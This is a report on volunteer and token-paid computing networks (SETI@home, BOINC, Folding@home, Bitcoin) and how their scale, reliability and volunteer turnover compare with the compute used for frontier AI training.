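# Volunteer and Token-Paid Computing Networks as Precedents for Pooled AI Compute

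## Pooled computing and the measures used to compare it

Pooled computing uses many machines, with many owners, for one large calculation. Since 1999 organisers have recruited those machines in two ways. In volunteer computing networks, people donate their devices' time and electricity to science. SETI@home searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of other civilisations, Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins, and most other volunteer projects run on a shared software platform, BOINC. In paid networks, owners earn cryptocurrency. Bitcoin is the largest of these, and Ethereum for some years paid people for work on graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip also used to train most AI models.

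These networks come up in debates about AI because the most capable models are trained in a few very large data centres. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring or regulating AI depend on such sites being easy to find, since they draw as much electricity as a city. If thousands of scattered owners could pool enough GPUs to train a model of the same size, that training could escape such rules. This was still a remote prospect in December 2025, when the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models of any kind. The older networks are the best available evidence of how large a pool of strangers' hardware can get, and Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as examples.

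### Work that splits and work that does not

A volunteer project starts with a calculation that its scientists can divide into self-contained pieces, called work units. The project's server sends one work unit to each computer in the network (a host), which runs it in the background and returns the answer. Programmers call such work embarrassingly parallel, meaning that the pieces don't need to exchange data while they run. Marking a national exam is similar. A thousand markers can each take home a bundle of scripts and mark it without consulting the others, and if one falls ill, someone else can mark that bundle a week later.

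Volunteer computing networks must tolerate unreliable hosts. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018), a description of the platform by the computer scientist who led its development, describes the hosts as anonymous, untrusted machines that differ in hardware and operating system and come and go without notice, which Anderson calls churn. Hosts also return wrong answers because of faulty chips and, occasionally, cheating. The usual defence is replication, in which the server gives the same work unit to two unrelated hosts and accepts the result only if they agree. In its basic form, replication reduces the network's effective capacity by at least half, though BOINC can recover most of that loss by checking hosts with a good record only occasionally. Anderson recommends volunteer computing when the goal is to finish many jobs a day and the time taken by any single job doesn't matter. He considers it a poor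 fit for work that needs extreme amounts of memory or storage, or that moves a lot of data for each unit of calculation.

Bitcoin mining can be divided among machines just as easily. Its proof-of-work scheme pays the first miner to find a number whose hash (a scrambled digest of fixed length) meets a target. Miners have no better method than guessing, and each machine can guess independently.

Work is tightly coupled when its parts must exchange results often before any of them can continue. Four people carrying a piano up a staircase work this way, because they have to adjust to one another at every step and can move only as fast as the slowest. More helpers across town would not speed them up. Neural network training, as developers normally do it, is tightly coupled.

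### The training loop

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training starts with parameters that predict badly and improves them in a loop. The machines run a batch of text through the network and compare its predictions with the text that actually follows. They use the errors to compute the gradient, a list of corrections with one entry for each parameter. They then apply the corrections, a step called the update, and repeat the process on the next batch with the new parameters.

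Training repeats this loop many times. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 updates as it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million.

The work within a single training step is fairly easy to split. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, every node holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of the step, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains, all the nodes must exchange and combine their gradients before any of them can update. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and in Epoch AI's hypothetical very large run, the nodes must make this exchange about every five seconds. A node that lags or drops out delays the rest. Developers therefore pack their chips together and join them with very fast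 links. Researchers have since found ways to exchange less data, less often, and without those methods there would be little point in asking whether a scattered pool could train a large model.

### Rates and totals

The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. A network's speed is measured in FLOP/s and a training run's size in total FLOP, so comparing them requires multiplying the network's speed by the time it runs. A network that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s) for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

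Epoch AI makes the same conversion for Folding@home. The network's peak rate of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, sustained for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to GPT-4's training run. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the network could hold its peak for 100 days and that machines working on separate proteins would be just as efficient training one model together.

The total computation needed to train a model depends on its size and the amount of training data. Running each token through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes twice as many, or four per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

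### Four measures of size

The number of devices is the easiest measure to understand but the least informative, because a phone and a server with eight GPUs each count as one device. Devices are also available for only part of the day. The studies that Anderson cites found desktop machines available about 60 per cent of the time and mobile ones about 40 per cent. In 2018 the roughly 700,000 devices active in volunteer projects delivered an average of 93 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 floating-point operations per second), or about 130 billion FLOP/s each. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip now commonly used as a unit of comparison, has a rated peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s, some 15,000 times as much. This ratio overstates the H100's advantage because it compares a theoretical peak in low-precision arithmetic with an actual average in mostly higher precision, but no reasonable correction would make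 700,000 volunteered devices comparable to 700,000 AI chips.

FLOP/s is a better measure, provided that the figure is identified as either peak, the rate if every arithmetic circuit were busy all the time, or sustained, the rate the machines actually achieve. Anderson multiplied more than 2 billion consumer computers by a peak of 3 teraFLOP/s (3 × 10^12) each to get 6,000 exaFLOP/s, about 65,000 times what the volunteer projects were delivering. Most of the difference comes from computers whose owners had never joined. He allowed for that, and for machines that are switched off, and still put the near-term potential at hundreds of exaFLOP/s. But even the devices that had joined delivered, on average, only about 4 per cent of the peak he gives for a current model. Data centres also fall short of their peaks, though by less. Epoch AI assumes that a large training run uses 30 per cent of peak.

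Comparisons also depend on precision. Chips can represent a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025), Huawei promises 1,000 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 524 in 8-bit from the same hardware. As far as Epoch AI could establish in its *Methodology*, most frontier training runs (those on the scale of the largest at a given date) use 8-bit numbers. Scientific simulation often needs 32 or 64 bits, so an exaFLOP/s of protein simulation is not equivalent to an exaFLOP/s of AI training. The comparison may even understate what volunteers' newer GPUs could do for AI, since some have circuits for short numbers that simulations don't use. Quoted speeds can also be inflated. In its data sheets, Nvidia normally assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications, which doubles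 the figure, so Epoch AI halves it before using it.

Bitcoin mining is measured by hash rate, the number of guesses made per second. Hash rate cannot be converted to FLOP/s, because computing a hash involves no floating-point arithmetic and miners use ASICs, chips that can only compute hashes.

Electrical power avoids this problem because every machine draws power, whatever arithmetic it does. But power doesn't measure how much computing a machine does per watt. The table compares the five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's late-November 2026 figures with a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It gives computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's peak 8-bit rate.

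| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |

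New Carlisle draws a quarter more power than Abilene and does a fifth less computing, because it uses an older Amazon chip. Computing per unit of power varies by a factor of two and a half among purpose-built AI sites, and would presumably vary more across a pool of household machines of every age. The power figures in the table cover only the capacity of the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, while Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. Outsiders have to estimate these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. About four times in five, the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

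When networks' machines have no other measure in common, they can still be compared by cost. Epoch AI multiplied one mining company's cost of adding hash rate by the hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network, and valued the network's hardware and infrastructure at about $30 billion. The same sum would pay for an AI site of roughly a gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This comparison shows how much capital a token can attract to a distributed network, but not what the network could compute. Bitcoin's mining machines cannot train AI models, so building the AI site would require another $30 billion.

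Cost estimates can also depend on power estimates. Epoch AI prices every data centre at the same $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, whatever chips it holds, so its cost figures are its power figures multiplied by a constant. Cost figures also depend on whose spending is counted. In 2018 a typical large BOINC project paid about $100,000 a year for servers and staff and received about one petaFLOP/s from volunteers, who paid for their own hardware and electricity. Anderson calculated that Amazon would have charged $42 million for the same computing power.

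### The frontier in late 2026

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, is the largest AI data centre by both power and computing capacity. It has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which give a peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. These figures come from a database that Epoch AI updated on 23 November 2026, and they will go out of date. New Carlisle led Epoch AI's ranking by power earlier that month, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 ran a single job for 100 days at 30 per cent of its peak, it would perform about 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP. However, several companies share the site, and a data centre's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

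Estimates of the compute used in training runs are less certain because developers seldom publish the numbers. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an October 2026 New York Times report that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 calculations, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

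Some leading models are smaller. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training that follows the first pass over text. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute, because a dangerous model might be trained on hardware too small for anyone to monitor. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic said only "most", so its strongest models may have used more. Both points seem fair, which makes a range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP a safer yardstick than any single number.

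To complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a pool would have to sustain about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That equals about 200,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak, or about an eighth of Colossus 2. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need a tenth of that rate to finish in the same time. A network that sustained one exaFLOP/s and lost nothing to communication would take a little over three years to finish the smaller run and about 32 years for the larger.

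## The operating record of SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home ran on volunteers' computers for almost 21 years, from May 1999 to March 2020, and by most counts never exceeded one petaFLOP/s. It is still useful for studying how a pool of volunteers' computers behaves over time, because its organisers at the University of California, Berkeley, have described its workings in unusual detail. They also turned its software into BOINC, which about 50 projects have used.

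David Gedye, Anderson's former teaching assistant at Berkeley, had the idea and brought it to him in early 1995. According to Anderson's *A brief history of BOINC* (2022), both men thought from the beginning that volunteers' computers could serve every science. They started with radio astronomy.

### The path of one work unit

SETI@home's data came from the 305-metre radio dish at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico. The project did not control where the telescope pointed. It recorded a copy of the signal while other astronomers mapped hydrogen or searched for pulsars. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI@home* that they kept a band 2.5 MHz wide around the frequency at which hydrogen atoms emit, because astronomers on other planets would probably be studying that frequency too. From 2006 the recorder took in 14 data streams at once, and the disks went to Berkeley by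 post.

A program there split each stream into 256 sub-bands and cut each sub-band into 107-second pieces called work units. Neighbouring work units overlapped by about 20 seconds. A fixed point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so the overlap ensured that at least one work unit held the whole crossing. Each work unit contained about a million four-bit samples, or half a megabyte. With all 14 streams running, every 87 seconds of observing produced 3,584 work units.

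The analysis required a lot of computation because the motion of a transmitter on another planet would make the received frequency drift, as a siren's pitch drops when an ambulance passes. Nobody knows how such a planet would be moving, so the host's program tried up to 123,000 drift rates. For each one, it cancelled the drift, computed the signal's spectrum at up to 15 resolutions, and searched the spectra for patterns with no known natural source, such as a steady narrow tone or three evenly spaced pulses. It reported at most 30 detections, along with the best pattern of each type, even if that pattern was too weak to count as a detection, so that the server always had something to check.

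Windows computers did 71 per cent of the project's computing. On these machines, the median work unit took 8,229 seconds (about two and a quarter hours) on an ordinary processor, or CPU. With versions of the program that used OpenCL, a programming library for GPUs, it took 548 seconds (about nine minutes) on Nvidia GPUs and 626 seconds on AMD GPUs. Another Nvidia version, which used the CUDA library, took 2,012 seconds, perhaps because it ran mostly on older cards. Together the GPU versions did 86 per cent of the Windows computing.

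Those are running times, and results could take much longer to come back. BOINC's client, the program that volunteers install, runs most scientific work at the lowest priority, and owners can set it to stop while they are using the machine. It saves its progress every few minutes and downloads work units ahead of time so that it can keep working if the connection fails. For work with no urgency, Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks. If the result has not arrived by then, the server treats the work as lost or abandoned and sends a copy to another host, so a host that disappears delays the project but does not cause it to lose data.

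Hosts start every exchange with the server, because home firewalls usually let outgoing web requests through. Hosts send nothing to one another, so the server handles all the traffic. SETI@home's team began with three desktop computers, which the traffic quickly overwhelmed, and ended with about 20 servers. Outgoing work units also saturated the laboratory's internet connection of 100 megabits per second, which could carry at most about two million half-megabyte downloads a day. The team rented a line ten times as fast and later moved the servers to the university's hosting centre.

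### Getting different machines to agree

Volunteers' computers returned wrong results to SETI@home for several reasons. Some owners ran their chips faster than the maker intended, and the chips overheated and made errors. Some versions of the program had bugs. A few volunteers hacked the software to collect credit, the project's points for completed work, without doing the work.

When the two hosts that received a work unit disagreed, the server sent it to a third, and so on until enough results matched. If third copies are rare and the server sends a share *q* of its work units to a second host, the network does about 1 + *q* pieces of work for each one it completes. The useful share of its capacity is then about 1/(1 + *q*), which is half when every work unit is checked (*q* = 1) and 97 per cent when three in a hundred are.

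BOINC lowers *q* through a method Anderson calls adaptive replication. For each host and program version, the server counts how many results in a row a second host has confirmed. It checks every result until the count reaches a threshold, then checks at random, with a probability that falls towards zero as the count rises. If a trusted host fails a check, the server goes back to checking all its work until the host has returned a run of valid results. The server keeps a separate count for each version because some computers are reliable on their CPU but unreliable on their GPU. Korpela and colleagues report that this method reduced checking at SETI@home to a few per cent of the network's capacity.

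The method works because most hosts are right nearly all the time. Anderson argues that it also keeps errors rare when some volunteers are malicious, though he gives no measured error rate. In principle, a cheater could return correct results until the server rarely checked them, then start submitting false ones. Cheaters at SETI@home could gain only a higher place in a league table, but a network that paid money for results would give them a stronger incentive. Some calculations are also easier to fake than others. Most large numbers are not prime, so a host that always answered "not prime" would usually match an honest one. Anderson advises projects with such calculations to require extra output that depends on the intermediate steps.

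Results from honest hosts can also differ, because processors and mathematical libraries round the last digits of a number differently, and these differences build up over a long calculation. SETI@home's server therefore treated two results as equal if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and quantities such as power were within 1 per cent.

Tolerances of this kind fail for many physical simulations. In a simulation of moving molecules, a rounding difference grows until two correct runs give very different results. Michela Taufer, the computational biologist who created the first BOINC project, got around this by grouping hosts into classes. Once one host has received a work unit, the server sends further copies only to hosts in the same class. In the coarser version, hosts in a class share an operating system and a make of CPU. Machines in one class compute identical results, so the server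 can compare them bit by bit. CPU and GPU versions of a program can also give valid results that don't match, so BOINC has a similar rule that keeps all copies of a work unit on one version. Both rules reduce the number of hosts that can check a given result.

Supporting such varied hardware also took a lot of programming. In 2018 SETI@home maintained 86 versions of its programs for nine combinations of processor and operating system. Volunteers wrote some of the best versions. BOINC lets computer owners run their own build of a project's program if the project publishes its code, and SETI@home's volunteers used this to write GPU versions and speed up the main algorithms. The team later adopted many of these versions as official. An organiser who wanted to copy SETI@home would need to attract volunteer programmers as well as computers.

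Volunteers have to trust the project because they let it run software on their computers. BOINC's client accepts only program files that carry the project's digital signature. Anderson recommends that projects sign these files on a computer that never connects to a network, so that an intruder who takes over the server cannot send malware to volunteers' computers.

### Volunteers and speed from 1999 to 2020

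SETI@home's launch drew news coverage around the world for about a year, and the project peaked at about one million active participants. Anderson recalls that at one point it was receiving more than 1,000 years of computer time a day. It would take 365,000 computers running nonstop to supply 1,000 years a day, so the average participant's machine was probably working less than half the day.

When the coverage stopped, volunteers began to leave. Many more left when the team moved the project to BOINC in 2005. With the old software, every volunteer had to install a new version whenever the scientists changed their analysis. BOINC removed that requirement, but people disliked the change and found the new program complicated. Anderson estimated that the move cut the volunteer base from about 600,000 to about 300,000.

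Korpela and colleagues report that between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, while the network's speed rose from about 100 teraFLOP/s to 600. The average computer's speed rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 0.3 billion operations per second to 4.3 billion. Part of this gain came from volunteers' ordinary purchases of newer computers. Much of the rest came from GPUs, starting around 2010, when cards capable of general scientific work became common.

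These speeds are estimates that depend on how BOINC awards credit. BOINC's *computing.php*, the script behind the totals on its website, gets the hosts' daily credit from an outside site, BOINCstats, and divides it by 200 million to get petaFLOP/s. One credit therefore represents about 4.3 × 10^11 floating-point operations. (Anderson's 2018 paper defines a credit as 200 times as much, which looks like a mistake.) For many kinds of work, BOINC calculates credit by multiplying running time by the hardware's peak speed, then scaling the result to match the most efficient version of the program. Even that version runs below peak speed, so credit awarded this way probably overstates the number of operations performed.

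Published figures for SETI@home's speed disagree. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) gave its actual performance as 3.5 petaFLOP/s, almost six times the speed that the 2025 paper gives for 2020, when the hardware was nine years newer. Anderson's 2018 figure for a project of SETI@home's size was about one petaFLOP/s. The 2025 paper puts the project's total computation at roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but running at the 2020 speed of 600 teraFLOP/s for all 14 years from 2006 to 2020 would produce only 2.7 × 10^23, and the slower early years cannot make up the difference. Either the network ran faster at some point between 2006 and 2020, or the total was calculated differently. The total is probably right to within a factor of a few.

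That figure is precise enough to compare with AI training. It is about ten times the computation needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, but less than 1 per cent of the 10^26 FLOP at the lower end of the current frontier. Colossus 2, running at 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak, would do the same number of operations in under 12 minutes, although SETI@home's operations used higher-precision numbers.

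The project stopped sending out work in March 2020. Hackaday's *Farewell SETI@Home* quotes the reasons given on the project's home page. The team had analysed all the data it needed for the time being, and managing the volunteers' computing took a lot of work. The scientists wanted to spend their time on the results instead. The volunteers had produced far more output than the scientists could examine by hand. In a companion paper, also titled *SETI@home*, Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) describe how they reduced about 12 billion detections to 20 million groups that might each have a single source in the sky. Experts inspected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring groups by eye and picked out roughly 200, which the team is checking with a larger telescope in China. Nobody has yet found a repeating signal from another civilisation.

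### BOINC and volunteer computing as a whole

Counts for the wider network are harder to compare because some cover only BOINC and others cover all volunteer projects. *Computer sharing loses momentum*, a *Nature* news story (Jones, 2014), reported that BOINC had 47 projects and 245,000 active users, down from a peak of about 350,000 in 2008. Anderson's figures for 2018 cover volunteer computing in general, while the latest count, from 13 August 2026, covers only BOINC.

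| Date | What the count covers | Active volunteers | Active devices | PetaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | SETI@home at its peak | about 1,000,000 | – | – |
| 2006 | SETI@home | – | 350,000 | 0.1 |
| 2008 | BOINC | about 350,000 | – | – |
| 2014 | BOINC | 245,000 | – | – |
| 2018 | All volunteer computing | about 200,000 | 700,000 | 93 |
| 2020 | SETI@home | – | 140,000 | 0.6 |
| 2026 | BOINC | 25,314 | 130,853 | 15.2 |

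The figures of 93 and 15 petaFLOP/s in the last column are not directly comparable, because the first, from 2018, presumably includes Folding@home, which has its own software. It predates Folding@home's surge in 2020. Anderson also mentions that three BOINC projects (SETI@home, Einstein@Home and Rosetta@home) averaged only about one petaFLOP/s each, so most of the 93 must have come from elsewhere. The BOINC rows can be compared with one another, and they show that BOINC had about a tenth as many active volunteers in 2026 as in 2014.

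The remaining volunteers seem to be enthusiasts, who run about five computers each, compared with three or four in the 2018 count. Their computers average about 116 billion operations per second, slightly less than the average device in 2018. If the two counts are at all comparable, better hardware is no longer making up for the loss of volunteers the way it did at SETI@home.

GPUs, which a future AI pool would also need, do most of the computing. Anderson's 700,000 devices in 2018 had 560,000 GPUs and about 4 million CPU cores. He put the average device's CPU speed at 16.5 billion operations per second, so the CPUs could have supplied at most 12 of the 93 petaFLOP/s, even running nonstop. GPUs must have supplied at least 87 per cent, very close to their share of SETI@home's computing on Windows.

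BOINC is now small by the standards of AI hardware. Twenty-five H100s running at 30 per cent of their 8-bit peak would match its 15.2 petaFLOP/s. Matching it at the precision that scientific simulations need would take many more chips, but they would still occupy only a small part of a data centre.

### Availability, churn and coupled work

Far more people have joined volunteer computing projects than are computing at any one time. Of the 2.7 million people who had registered with BOINC projects by 2014, only 9 per cent were active. SETI@home had attracted over 5 million participants by 2011, several times its highest number at any one time. Active volunteers' machines are also available only part of the time, 60 per cent for desktops and 40 per cent for mobile devices. BOINC's client measures how much of the time each host can compute, and the server uses the average to judge whether the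 host will meet a deadline. A computer that runs every night and one that runs only at weekends may have the same average, which Anderson lists as a weakness in BOINC's predictions.

Churn disrupts long calculations most. Climateprediction.net, a BOINC project at Oxford University, sent out climate simulations that took up to six months on some computers, and not all of them finished. Anderson added a feature that let hosts send back intermediate results and earn partial credit, so that an abandoned run was not a complete loss. He advises projects to make work units that take about an hour, partly because volunteers lose interest in longer ones.

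Slow hosts also delay scientists who need a whole batch of results. Most results come back promptly, but the scientists must wait for the last few. In 2018, Anderson proposed that BOINC give the last work units to its fastest and most reliable hosts, or send out extra copies. BOINC had no support for finishing a job as quickly as possible or for running jobs that depend on one another. He wrote that adding this support would require developers to rework all of BOINC's scheduling.

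Jaspal Subhlok's group at the University of Houston tried to run tightly coupled work on BOINC. Their project, Volpex, adapted a standard method of parallel programming to home computers. Subhlok designed it to cope with slow and missing machines, and the group ran a real application on it in a limited test. No science project adopted it, and Anderson doubts that it would have worked well in practice.

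Travis Desell, the creator of the astronomy project Milkyway@home, had more success by changing the algorithm. The project used a genetic algorithm, which tests a generation of candidate solutions and breeds the next generation from the best. Usually, each generation must finish before the next can begin, so every host waits for the slowest one. Desell's version creates new candidates from whatever results have arrived, so no host has to wait for another, and late results can still contribute. Scattered machines likewise become more useful for a training run when the algorithm tolerates missing and late results, provided that it still finds good answers.

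### Why people join and why they leave

SETI@home's organisers learned early that an interest in aliens was only one of the volunteers' motives. Studies cited by Korpela and colleagues find that people also take part in volunteer computing and other citizen science for competition and companionship. The project's website ranked volunteers by the computing they had contributed, and some responded by installing the program on more machines or buying computers with several GPUs just to run it. Volunteers could also form teams, usually by country, institution or type of computer, and Anderson calls these teams wildly successful. The teams competed with one another, which gave their members a reason to recruit friends and family.

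Credit could also discourage volunteers from switching projects, because those with a large total at one did not want to start again from zero at another. Anderson's group responded by adding up each person's credit across all projects, and volunteers built websites to display the combined rankings. Some also created Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards people according to their BOINC credit.

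The best-known estimate of take-up is that 5 to 10 per cent of people who learn about volunteer computing will participate, and Anderson bases his forecasts of future capacity on it. The evidence for it looks thin and appears to come from David Toth, a computer scientist who showed three groups of students at Merrimack College different descriptions of BOINC, one stressing the science, another the credit and competition, and another the community. All three worked about equally well. Roughly 5 per cent of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and another 10 to 15 per cent said they might. These stated intentions, from students at one college, do not show how many would have installed the program or kept running it for a year.

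Surveys of volunteers have found that most are middle-aged men who work in information technology. In 2011 Oded Nov, a professor at New York University, began a more detailed study that combined a questionnaire with records of how much computing each volunteer had done and how often they posted on the message boards. The study produced six papers. Anderson admits that his team changed nothing in BOINC as a result and thinks they should have.

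Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own branded version of BOINC's software to reach a broader public, but none of these campaigns produced a significant lasting increase in volunteers. Anderson noticed that the new BOINC projects attracted far less publicity than SETI@home had in its first year, and later called this a bad omen.

Anderson also blames his own decision to make each BOINC project run its own server, write its own software and find its own volunteers. He expected the projects to compete for volunteers by publicising themselves, but volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew. A scientist who started a new one therefore had to invest heavily with no assurance of getting any computing power, and the public saw dozens of unfamiliar names. He later built Science United, a site where volunteers choose a field such as medicine or physics and the software chooses the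 project, but it came too late to make much difference. In *The Dawn of BOINC*, slides for a talk, Anderson (2024) summed up the state of the platform as "Stagnation" and listed three developers, all of whom had other work.

Anderson founded BOINC, and his explanation is an insider's judgement that is hard to test. Folding@home gives it some support. That project kept a single name and its own software, and by Anderson's account it held steady while BOINC declined. But SETI@home also had a single famous name and still lost most of its volunteers. Publicity seems to bring people in for a year or so, after which a project depends on the minority who enjoy the hobby.

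### Who pays for the computing

Volunteer computing appears to cost scientists far less than cloud computing. Anderson's comparison uses an Amazon machine that cost $0.24 an hour and delivered 50 billion operations per second. Renting the 20,000 machines needed for one petaFLOP/s would cost $42 million a year, 420 times the $100,000 that a typical project spends. The Amazon machine's performance figure comes from a study published in 2010, and cloud hardware had improved by 2018, so by then the comparison probably overstated volunteer computing's cost advantage.

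A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the volunteers' spending, which can be large. If each of SETI@home's 140,000 computers in 2020 drew an extra 100 watts for 60 per cent of the time, the network used an average of 8.4 megawatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the volunteers' electricity would have cost about $11 million a year, more than a hundred times Anderson's figure for running a typical project. The wattage and price are assumptions, but no plausible values would make the volunteers' costs small compared with the project's.

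It is less clear whether the arrangement wastes energy. Data-centre machines do more computing per watt than many home computers, but they also need air conditioning, which home computers generally do not. In a cold climate, a home computer's heat also warms the house, and Anderson points out that the net energy use may then be zero. In a hot climate, the volunteer may also have to pay for the electricity to remove that heat.

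## Folding@home's surge in 2020 and its decline

At the start of 2020, about 30,000 devices were running Folding@home. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the total passed a million in less than three months. The project didn't pay the newcomers, so this is the closest volunteer computing has come to an experiment in recruiting by appeal to a cause, although the pandemic also kept people at home with free time. By October 2025, the network's speed, as reported on its own website, was about 1 per cent of its peak and a quarter of its pre-pandemic level.

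### Replacing one long simulation with many short ones

Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University launched Folding@home in October 2000 to study how proteins fold into their working shapes. *Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023) describes its approach as massively parallel, although the calculation is sequential. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces on every atom of the protein and the water around it, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds) and needs the positions from the step before. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), a processor of the project's early years could simulate about one nanosecond a day. Many proteins take about a millisecond, or a million nanoseconds, to fold, so one processor would have needed about 2,700 years to simulate the process. Extra processors could not simply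 share the job, because the second half of a simulation cannot start until the first half is finished.

Pande's group got around this by using the randomness of folding. A protein spends most of its time jiggling in one shape, then jumps quickly to another. Suppose a jump is equally likely at any moment and comes after an average wait of 10 microseconds. A simulation of 100 nanoseconds then has about a 1 per cent chance of showing the jump, and 10,000 such simulations will show about 100 jumps. In general, *M* simulations of length *t* will show about *Mt/τ* jumps when the average wait is *τ*, provided *t* is much shorter than *τ* but long enough for the jump itself. The simulations can all run at the same time. In its first year the project attracted more than 40,000 participants, who supplied 10,000 years of processor time.

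Folding usually takes several jumps, and a short simulation may show only one of them. Researchers join the pieces with a statistical summary called a Markov state model. They sort the snapshots from all the simulations into a few thousand groups of similar shapes, called states, and count how often a protein in state *i* turned up in state *j* a fixed time later. Dividing that count by all departures from *i* gives the probability of the move. If one volunteer's simulation goes from shape A to shape B, and another's goes from B to C, the model can estimate how often a protein would go from A to C, even though no simulation covered the whole path. It can also estimate how much of its time the protein spends in each shape. Both estimates assume that the protein's next move depends only on its present state, which is only approximately true, and only if the researchers choose the states well.

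The model cannot include a shape that no simulation has reached, and simulations that start from the same shape mostly reach the same others. Adaptive sampling reduces this waste by using early results to choose later starting points. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, used a version called FAST. They ran a batch of simulations, built a Markov state model from it, ranked the states by how likely a new simulation from each was to yield something useful, and started the next batch from the highest-ranked states. For the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to attach to human cells, they gave higher ranks to shapes that had opened wider, but also gave weight to exploration so that the search would not get stuck on one route.

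Simulations within a batch are independent, but each batch depends on the one before. The search for the opening of the SARS-CoV-2 spike took 22 batches, each with 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds. Zimmerman and colleagues ran these batches on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, then used a varied set of shapes from the finished search as starting points for the volunteers' simulations. The cloud work came to 19 microseconds of simulated time, about 2 per cent of the spike's total of more than 1,100. The paper gives no reason for this division, but speed was probably a factor. Volunteers' machines took anything from tens of minutes to a few days to return a work unit, and each batch would have had to wait for its slowest simulation. DeepSeek-V3's training required far more sequential steps, with 235,000 updates.

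The volunteers' share of the work is also partly sequential, because each simulation stretches over many work units and each unit begins where the last one ended. If a machine disappears, its simulation stops until the server reissues the work unit, while the other simulations continue. Folding@home normally sends a work unit to only one machine, so it avoids the repeated computation that BOINC projects use to check results. It relies instead on checks within the software, which it needs because volunteers' hardware can make errors. In 2010 researchers tested GPUs across more than 20,000 of its hosts and detected occasional memory errors in two thirds of the cards.

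### The PlayStation 3 and the volunteers before 2020

The pandemic surge was Folding@home's second. The first began in March 2007, when Sony and Pande's group released a version of the program for the PlayStation 3 console. According to project statistics reproduced in Coding Horror's blog post *Folding* (2007), about 27,000 consoles supplied 72 per cent of the network's speed that month, while 160,000 Windows computers supplied 17 per cent. The project then halved the speed it credited to each console, which would have cut the consoles' share to about 56 per cent. By September the network had reached one petaFLOP/s, a first for distributed computing, and ABC News' *Folding@Home Protein Project Hits a Petaflop* put the consoles' share at 80 per cent.

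Sony ended the program in November 2012. By then, more than 15 million people had contributed just over 100 million hours, or only about seven hours each. The loss did little damage because GPUs in ordinary computers had taken over most of the work.

Folding@home, like BOINC, was losing volunteers in these years. In a forum thread called *Number of active folders going down?*, one volunteer described replacing four old computers with a single GPU, and Pande replied that the network's speed looked high even though the number of processors was dropping. In *FAH hardware usage statistics?*, another volunteer compared the official counts for April 2014 and October 2015 and found that the number of Windows machines had fallen by three quarters while the number of Linux machines had tripled. The volunteer guessed that gamers were leaving and server owners were joining. So Folding@home entered 2020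 with a small base of committed people and fairly powerful machines.

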